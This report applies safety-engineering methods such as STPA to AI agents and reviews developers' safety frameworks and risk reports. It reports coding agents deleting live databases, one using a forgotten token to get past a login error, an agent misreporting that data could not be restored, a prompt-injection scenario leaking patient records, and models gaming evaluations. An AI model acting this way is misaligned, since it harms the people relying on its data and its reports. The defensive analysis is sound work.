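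Bengio and colleagues consider layers of protection useful against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but generally not sufficient for what they call systemic risks, such as job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of an industry in a few companies. A filter can block a request for help with a weapon, but if employers gradually hire fewer junior staff because AI does the work, there may be no single request to block. Every system involved may be working as its buyers want.

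The same problem affects other parts of system safety. An engineer can trace an overdose back to a clamp or a label, but a fall in hiring has many causes, including interest rates and government policy. Changes to labour law or taxes may do more to address it than any change to the model. The Report's definition of a hazard includes "social disruption", so an AI developer that used it could have hazard log entries that its engineers cannot close.

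### Is the focus still too technical?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, published a reply to the 2025 edition about a week after it appeared. Dobbe welcomes the reference to system safety but points out that the executive summary omits it. Dobbe thinks the experts still mostly treat safety as the reliability of a model's outputs, when it is a property of the whole system of technology, people and organisations.

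For example, a face recognition system can identify people accurately and still do serious harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Better accuracy would make that use more dangerous. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots have up-to-date measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, because nobody can establish that a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would choose a simpler system that engineers can analyse. This advice suits a hospital that wants a breathing monitor, since the hospital controls where the monitor goes and needs it for only one task. Choosing the simpler system also eliminates hazards, a step missing from the Report's definition.

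The argument is less helpful against misuse. If a stranger wants to use a model to design a weapon, the developer cannot redesign the stranger's workplace or train the staff, so what the model can do and who can access it matter a great deal. The disagreement is also narrower than the title of Dobbe's paper suggests, because Bengio and colleagues themselves criticise current evaluations for concentrating on the model and neglecting its users and the settings in which they use it.

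### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, AI researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and is meant to complement the Report by setting a research agenda. Casper and Mindermann, who led the writing with Oskar Galeev, had both worked on the 2025 Report, Mindermann as its scientific lead. Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee. The Consensus is therefore more a continuation of the Report's thinking than an independent check on it.

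It has a section on system safety assessment, which pays more attention to management than the 2026 Report's table entry does. Casper and Mindermann give the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its AI system. The company might quickly pass the problem to senior staff and try to fix it, or play it down because it has other priorities. The same model poses a different risk depending on how the company responds. NASA's managers faced a similar choice when engineers raised concerns about the foam that hit Columbia.

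They report that audits of organisational safety are "not common" in AI. They give no count, so this is an expert judgement, though contributors from several leading developers were well placed to know. They also say, again without figures, that most safety-related failures stem partly from how organisations manage risk. The accidents at NASA and Boeing make that plausible but don't show how often it is true of AI.

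The section repeats one of the Report's weaknesses. It describes a system safety assessment as a check that a critical system keeps working as intended despite human error, insider threats or failed components. This description is closer to reliability, though the section also includes harm from interactions among several AI systems and people. Elsewhere in the Consensus, Casper and Mindermann write that OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o agreed with users too readily, even affirming self-harm. An assessor who looked only for failed components would probably have missed this too.

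Contributors to the Consensus consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its weights are released for download. This fits the military order of preference, which puts eliminating hazards first. The contributors also report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models could help someone make biological weapons. Those developers cannot honestly base a safety case on the claim that the model is too weak to help.

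Casper and Mindermann also mention that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks, the published plans for managing severe risks, after a model crossed an old threshold or when new regulations took effect. Better evidence can justify moving a threshold, but NASA's engineers also had reasons each time they accepted more damage to the shuttle's O-rings. To judge whether a change was justified, an auditor would need to see what the company knew at the time and who approved it, which testing the model would not reveal.

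## Analysing the hazards of a general-purpose AI system

A company that uses a general-purpose AI model can analyse its hazards with STPA, as the pump's engineers did. Suppose a company runs online appointment booking for 300 dental practices, and its engineers use a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes code and chooses commands to run. The program runs each command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next command. This can continue for dozens of rounds without anyone's help.

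The company rents its database from a hosting provider. The live database holds real appointments and patients' details, and engineers test changes on a second copy, called staging. Engineers and their programs send commands to the host using a token, a long password for software. The engineers intend the agent to work only on staging.

### Losses and hazards

The team wants to prevent three losses: dentists lose their appointment records, strangers see patients' details, or practices cannot use the booking service during working hours. It lists three hazards that could lead to them:

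- Live data are missing or wrong, and nobody has a usable copy.
- Patients' details are in a place where unauthorised people can read them.
- The booking service cannot reach its database.

The list leaves out the agent because an engineer's typing mistake could create the same conditions. Reversing the first hazard gives the constraint that the company must always have a usable copy of its live data, whatever happens to the original.

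### When a model has no fixed use

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Participants asked how FMEA or STPA could work for a large language model, which may have no defined application or very many.

This objection is a bigger problem for the model's developer than for the booking company. The company cannot predict everything its engineers will ask the agent to do, but it can find out what the agent can change. The agent can delete live data only if it can find a token that allows this, so the team can search the engineers' laptops for such tokens.

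*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends building agents for one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a wide scope. If the booking company applied this advice to every agent, it would lose much of what makes a coding agent useful, but it could apply it to any agent that works on live systems.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way an AI system could cause harm, so they have assessors sample the possibilities. The assessors work through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it can affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm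 the system could cause by doing a task badly and by doing it well. This makes it harder to overlook a whole category of harm, but the assessors cannot know how much their sample has missed.

McDermid and colleagues propose combining the developer's analysis with the user's. The developer would describe general ways the model departs from what people intend, which they call "deviation classes". Engineers who know a particular use would then ask how each class could appear there, much as a HAZOP team applies its guide words. One known class is that models can perform worse in conditions that differ from those in their training. For this class, a maker of self-driving cars would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to send a car the wrong way.

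The developer might tell the booking company that the model tends to look for ways around error messages. The company's engineers would then check their own laptops for anything the agent could use to do this, and might find a token.

McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. An analyst can recognise a deviation only by knowing what the system should have done, which is often unclear for a general-purpose model. They also think analysis by hand would be too slow for AI, so it would need software support. Developers would also have to tell customers about their models' weaknesses in useful detail, which they may be reluctant to do.

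Some hazards are too broad for any one user to analyse. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the booking systems for all forms of transport failing in the same way at once. They suggest that national AI regulators should study such risks and that each industry's regulators should deal with narrower ones.

### The control structure

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
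| Model developer | Trains and releases the model, sets its default behaviour | Test results, customers' reports |
| Booking company | Issues tokens, decides what the agent may reach, arranges backups | Access logs, incident reports |
| Engineer | Gives the agent tasks, approves or stops its commands | The agent's messages, the host's web page |
| Agent | Edits code, sends commands to the host | Files, error messages, results of commands |
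| Host's software | Changes, copies or deletes the database | Commands, state of the storage |

The database is at the bottom of the diagram because it controls nothing. The model is a single box, although it contains billions of learned numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but cannot usefully divide a neural network this way.

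The diagram already shows two weaknesses. The engineer learns about the database mostly from the agent's messages, so an error in those messages could mislead the engineer about the damage. The host's software checks only whether the token is valid, so it treats a command from the agent the same as one from an engineer.

### Four unsafe control actions

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
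| Not given | The engineer does not stop the agent when it starts changing the live database | Missing or wrong data |
| Wrongly given | The agent deletes the storage volume that holds the live database | Missing data, no service |
| Wrong time or order | The agent restructures the live tables before the host has finished a backup | Missing or wrong data |
| Wrong duration | The company leaves the agent's access to patient records open after the task that needed it | Exposed patient details |

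A full analysis would have many more entries, including some for the model's developer, such as releasing an update without telling customers that it handles deletion commands differently.

### Two scenarios

In the first scenario, an engineer asks the agent to fix a fault on staging, and the agent gets a login error. It searches the laptop for another way in and finds a token that a colleague created months ago for a different job. The token gives access to everything in the company's account. The agent wrongly identifies the live volume as part of staging and sends a command to delete it, and the host's software carries out the command. The backups are on the same volume, so they are deleted too.

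No component has failed in this scenario. The token is valid, the host's software follows its specification, and the agent is trying to complete its task. The causes include the agent's wrong process model, a token with too much access, and a storage arrangement that lets one command defeat two protections.

In the second scenario, the company gives the agent access to patient records for a one-day job, and nobody is responsible for removing that access. A month later, an attacker sends the company a support message containing hidden instructions to copy the records to a public web page. An engineer asks the agent to investigate the message, and the agent follows the hidden instructions.

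Brown and Cox's objection that attackers look for the weakest point applies here too, and is most serious for a control that works only most of the time. If a filter catches 99% of hidden instructions, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, even if the attempts are independent and the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

STPA can still help, because an analyst can study a dangerous command without knowing the sender's motive. A rule that patient records may never leave the company's systems applies whether an agent is confused or deceived. Analysts also need to ask what an intelligent opponent would try next. The four types of unsafe control action do not prompt this question, so a security specialist should join the team.

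### Choosing controls

The table applies the Department of Defense's order of preference to the agent.

| Level | Control | What it leaves uncontrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Eliminate | Run the agent on a separate machine with invented data and no route to the live system | Faulty code that an engineer later releases |
| 2. Change the design | Delay every deletion by 48 hours; keep backups with another provider, under another login | Theft, and errors that nobody notices for weeks |
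| 3. Engineered features | Put a program between the agent and the host that refuses dangerous commands | Dangerous commands that its rules do not cover |
| 4. Warnings | Alert an engineer when the agent touches the live database | Damage that takes only seconds |
| 5. Instructions and training | Tell the agent not to change live data; teach engineers to check its work | Instructions that the agent does not follow |

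The first control would prevent both scenarios, and it suits most coding work. For the few jobs that need the live database, the company should combine the second and third. These controls also create hazards. A second set of backups gives thieves another target, and a delayed deletion keeps a patient's record for two days after the patient asks the company to erase it.

Many companies instead have an engineer approve each command. If the agent sends 200 commands a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the engineer will see one dangerous command every 50 days, among 9,999 harmless ones. Most people would soon approve commands without reading them.

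Doshi and colleagues propose a way to ask less often. A program outside the agent checks each command against four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example for the booking company |
| --- | --- |
| Always block | Deleting a live volume |
| Always require | A finished backup before any change to live tables |
| Always allow | Any command on staging |
| Ask a person | Changing live tables |

They derived such rules by applying STPA's steps to an imaginary calendar agent. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools work correctly.

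Doshi and colleagues then built a model of the agent in Alloy, the language that Jackson used to check an STPA example. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of commands that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce them, so they could not test a working agent. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a toolmaker labels private data as public, the program will let the data through.

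Some companies use one AI model to check another. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so one deceptive message could mislead both. A fixed rule that blocks deletion does not have this weakness.

### Comparison with two real deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction not to change live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

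The freeze was an instruction, the weakest kind of control, and nothing enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced stronger controls. Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its system for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. An analysis that followed the order of preference would have recommended separating the databases from the start, because this removes the hazard from most work.

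The second case is closer to the first scenario. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS was out of action for 30 hours.

The hosting provider, Railway, published its own report of the incident. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. People who deleted a volume on Railway's web page had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately.

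Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

An analyst who already knows of such incidents can easily write scenarios that match them, so it is more useful to look for what the scenarios missed. They missed that, in both cases, people received wrong information about whether they could recover the data. Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but Lemkin restored it anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already explained how to do this. At Railway, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the web page, and PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later recovered all the data.

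The booking company's team should therefore add a fifth unsafe control action: the engineer does not restore the data because the agent or the web page wrongly indicates that no copy exists. The control diagram already showed the weak feedback, but the team had not considered how it could affect recovery. A suitable requirement is that engineers can check the backups without using the agent or the host's web page.

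Railway also had an earlier warning when another customer lost a volume on 13 April, about eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent sent the command. A safety team that reopened its hazard log after this loss would have asked why the web page had a protection that the API lacked.

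Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that both routes now allow 48 hours to undo a deletion. This prevents only immediate deletion, though Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward". An agent can still overwrite good data with bad, and a small firm might not notice a deletion within 48 hours over a long weekend.

### Estimating risk without failure rates

A manager choosing between these controls will want to know how often the agent is likely to delete something important. There are no tables of failure rates for a new model, and its behaviour may change with the next update. An interviewee in Rismani and colleagues' study said of future risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely."

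Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact rates. Assessors place each harm in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood, the lowest of which is for odds beyond one in a trillion. To estimate a likelihood, they split a scenario into steps. For the booking company, the chance that one task leads to a permanent loss of data is

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{delete} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{no copy} \mid \text{delete})$$

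The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the agent can reach the live database in 10% to 100% of tasks, deletes it in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of those, and leaves no usable copy in 1% to 10% of deletions. Each range covers a factor of ten, so the probability of permanent data loss per task covers a factor of 1,000, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. At 50,000 tasks a year, the company would permanently lose its data between once in 2,000 years and once in two years.

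That estimate is too imprecise for setting an insurance premium, but it can still help with a decision. If the backups are on the same volume as the live data, the last probability is close to 1. The estimate then rises to between once in 20 years and five times a year, so the company should move its backups even if the low end is right.

Assessors make their own estimates first, then compare their reasons if they disagree widely. The final report uses the highest well-supported estimate, to avoid understating the risk. However, adding a scenario can raise the highest score but never lower it, so a developer whose assessors search thoroughly could look more dangerous than one whose assessors stop early. The method also combines severity and likelihood in a matrix, so some of Cox's criticisms apply to it.

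Wisakanto and colleagues provided a spreadsheet for the method, which was in "initial user testing". Specialists in other high-risk fields liked how it divides up scenarios and records assumptions, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors' judgement. The researchers leave future studies to measure how many hazards the method finds and whether different teams reach similar results. Until then, assessors' written reasons are probably more useful than their scores.

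The booking company can also collect its own data. If the program that blocks dangerous commands records six attempts to delete a live volume in 50,000 tasks, the rate is about 1 in 8,000. These attempts are near misses, like the pump's stuck clamps. The company should start a new count whenever the developer updates the model.

### Tests and real use

The company could also test the agent before using it. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous deletion would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real work. They often don't, because a typical test might have a small, tidy database, clear instructions and no forgotten token on the laptop.

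A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to "game" its evaluation. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tests and is always careful in those. Only the other 300 tests reveal anything about its normal behaviour, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound at all. The testers may not be able to tell how many tests it recognised.

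More realistic tests help. The company could replay tasks from its own records, leave a fake token on the test machine, and compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work. None of this rules out a difference that the testers have not noticed.

Where possible, it is better to test the control instead of the model. An engineer can send the deletion command directly and see whether the blocking program refuses it. The model takes no part in this test, so it cannot affect the result. For a similar reason, Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to enforce the rules. This approach does not work for every hazard. If the agent writes code that occasionally books two patients into the same slot, there is no single command to block, so the company has to rely on reviewing the code and monitoring the service.

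The acceptable test result also depends on how the system is used. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas in the work they reviewed, attempts to make AI models break their rules sometimes succeeded in tens of percent of cases. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context. An agent that obeys one hidden instruction in five can do little damage on a machine that holds only invented data, but nobody should give it access to patient records.

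### What researchers have tried so far

Rismani and colleagues interviewed participants between June and August 2022. They spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked participants how they would use the methods. Participants thought both would bring useful structure to their work. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people could lose, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

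The interviews collected first impressions from 30 people without expertise in safety engineering, only two of whom were engineers. Nobody carried out a full analysis, and the interviews were too short to discuss STPA's last step properly. They are better evidence about obstacles inside companies than about how well the methods find hazards.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and applied STPA to three kinds of AI system:

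| System | Type of model | Main sources of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning of blood infection in premature babies | Linear regression, a simple statistical model | A meeting with developers, a published paper |
| Automatic insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Images for planning videos | Generative model that turns text into pictures | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

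The researchers found that STPA's main ideas and steps worked for all three systems, but that analysts needed extra guidance where a model was hard to inspect, acted on its own or produced complex output. They wrote a guideline called PHASE to provide it. The range of systems makes the finding more convincing, and the researchers had access to people who knew the designs. But they judged the method mainly by their own experience of using it, so the study cannot show that another team would find the same hazards or that FMEA would have missed them. Only the image generator comes close to a general-purpose system.

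Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's secrets. Mylius worked from a published scenario, not a real system, and traced one of 18 hazards to a few example causes. The exercise shows that an analyst can describe such a system in STPA's terms. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found those causes, and recommends a trial with information from a developer.

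People at AI companies often object that the analysis takes too much effort, since they release new models quickly. Mylius replies that teams can start with one serious loss and reuse much of the work for other products. The main evidence is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. If that estimate is right, the pilot took little effort for what it found. However, the engineers were studying the reliability of an online service, and it is easier to link a defect to an incident that has already happened than to one that has not. Mylius suggests that an AI company assign one or two people to a single threat, record the hours they spend, and compare the hazards they find with those on its existing list.

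Mylius also expects AI models to do more of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. This would save time but create another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools and identifies several hazards. For example, someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis, or the tool could send out a report that still contains known errors. If the booking company used such a tool, an engineer would need to check its output against the real tokens, backups and access logs.

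## Judging an AI developer's safety management

The booking company can search its own laptops for forgotten tokens, but it cannot inspect the developer that trained its agent's model. Customers, regulators and employees have the same problem, so they have to judge a developer by the evidence it is willing to show them. They need to ask it much the same questions they would ask a pump manufacturer.

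| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a hazard log? | A list of hazards with owners, controls and evidence, which auditors can read | A list of test scores |
| Who may accept a risk? | A named person, more senior for higher risks | "Leadership", or an unnamed committee |
| Is that person independent of the release schedule? | Someone with no launch target can stop a release | Safety staff can only advise |
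| What triggers a new analysis? | A new model, new tools, new kinds of user or a serious incident | Only a date in the calendar |
| How does the company report incidents? | It has deadlines for telling the people affected | It decides case by case |
| What happens to withdrawn models? | Someone tracks the remaining copies and uses | The plan ends at release |

A company may do good work without publishing it, so a missing answer is a reason to ask again and does not prove a fault.

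### What the published frameworks answer

Many leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, which is a plan for managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

NVIDIA comes closest to describing a hazard log, with a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" linked to its assets. No company publishes severity and probability ratings for the scenarios it has modelled. Most monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none commits to a process for finding kinds missing from its list. An infusion pump manufacturer that worked this way might study overdoses thoroughly but never consider infection.

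The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares who makes the decisions. The table uses documents available by 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who oversees the decision | Outside audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | About once a year, of procedure only |
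| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee, which can reverse the decision | Of security controls |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | No board committee named | None described |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board, with unspecified powers over releases | None described |
| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named | None described |

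Anthropic has one rule that resembles the military practice of sending higher risks to more senior officials. If the company justifies a release largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. The institute found it unclear whether they can veto other decisions. At OpenAI, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, according to Stelling and colleagues.

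Outsiders also can't easily tell how independent the safety staff are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An auditor should ask whether the safety staff can delay a launch and whether they have ever done so.

The US military requires someone to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it. With an AI agent, exposure begins when the company's own staff start using it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to internal use, so others may do no better.

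Companies differ widely in what makes them test a model again. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for setting testing intervals by both time and computing power, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled, which can raise the risk even when the model stays the same.

The frameworks barely cover withdrawing a released model. Anthropic mentions it as a last resort, and OpenAI's framework does not address it. Developers may have to withdraw a model at short notice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it also needs to know which customers depend on the model, whether staff still use it and who holds copies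 of the weights.

### How capability thresholds work

Most developers set capability thresholds instead of rating hazards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines these as points where particular capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". The developer tests each new model and has to strengthen its safeguards if the model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, the first time the company had given a model that rating. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without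 a person guiding each step.

OpenAI did not have to estimate how often anyone would use Astra for an attack. This is the main advantage of a threshold, and the military's software criticality index has it too.

But a threshold applies to a model, whereas a risk rating applies to a hazard in a system that people use. Suppose one model is just above a threshold and available to 1,000 vetted researchers, and another is just below it and has 100 million users. One user in a million attempts an attack. Every attempt succeeds with the stronger model, and one in 100 succeeds with the weaker one. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 for the stronger model and 1 for the weaker one, which is 1,000 times higher even though the weaker model needs no extra safeguards under the threshold.

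Some harm also requires no unusual capability. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only a valid token and a single command.

Stelling and colleagues found that most thresholds are vague, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One of OpenAI's thresholds is more precise. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. No company sets a comparable figure for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed.

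A risk rating combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but no company states what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give an acceptable probability for it.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work.

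The latest scores found for this report are the Future of Life Institute's, from July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Future of Life Institute, frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not graded |
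| Meta | 21% | 15% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | – |

Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall and 75% for governance. The gap in governance is the most damaging result, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

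The percentages look more exact than they are. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which took the criteria from a proposal by one of its researchers. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores cover what companies promise, not how well the promises work or whether companies keep them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored.

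The Future of Life Institute looked at a wider range of evidence, which may explain why it ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. But its overall grades partly reflect its own priorities, since companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. Both studies rank the same two companies first and second, and both find that independent oversight is weak. Neither shows that companies with better scores have fewer accidents.

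The institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause if they could not make a model safe. Some of the companies now make their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic justified this in its older policy by saying that its model would add little risk if a competitor had already released a similar one without equivalent safeguards. That may be true of each release, but the reasoning allows the "boiling frog" problem that the International AI Safety Report describes.

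### Safety cases for frontier AI

A developer that has crossed a threshold still has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It can do this with a safety case, for which Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | How it could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm | The model recognises tests and hides what it can do |
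| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it | A safeguard has failed and nobody has noticed |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt the harm | Good behaviour in tests does not carry over to real use |

Anthropic has published the most developed examples described here. It began with a pilot report in which it argued that its summer 2025 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

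Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument in its section on misalignment, where models act against their developers' intentions. One of the section's eight main claims is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is much like the pump team's claim to have found the important overdose hazards. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The section includes a review by Claude, but this should not count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

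Judging such a report depends heavily on what its words for likelihood mean. Anthropic considers unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Suppose "very unlikely" meant a 1% to 5% chance and "somewhat likely" meant 50% to 70%. The chance of misalignment that the safeguards would not contain would then be between 0.3% and 2.5%. People could reasonably disagree about whether 2.5% is low enough when the possible result is a catastrophe.

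Control arguments also depend on someone checking the controls. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, but a control that can be out of action for eleven months needs more frequent tests, as does the pump's barcode lock.

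### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the evidence for this conclusion inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use with too few participants, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

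A correct conclusion with a weak argument is dangerous because people relying on the argument may not notice when the conclusion stops being true. The Nimrod's owners had a similar problem when they assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

Under a version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July, the company crosses a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

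According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

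The disagreement matters because the developer decides when it has crossed its own threshold, much as NASA's shuttle managers decided what counted as an anomaly.

Anthropic also controls much of what outsiders can read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable because publishing a faster research method could increase the risk. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, so a regulator with access to the full evidence would be a better check.

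The terms of these reviews are improving. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had much more internal data and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information.

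Outside review is still largely by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering agents used inside the companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

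### OpenAI's agent incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publishing them is a good sign. Other developers can learn from the cases, and a company that hid its incidents would look safer than it was. But several months is a long time to wait for a warning about agents that customers may be using.

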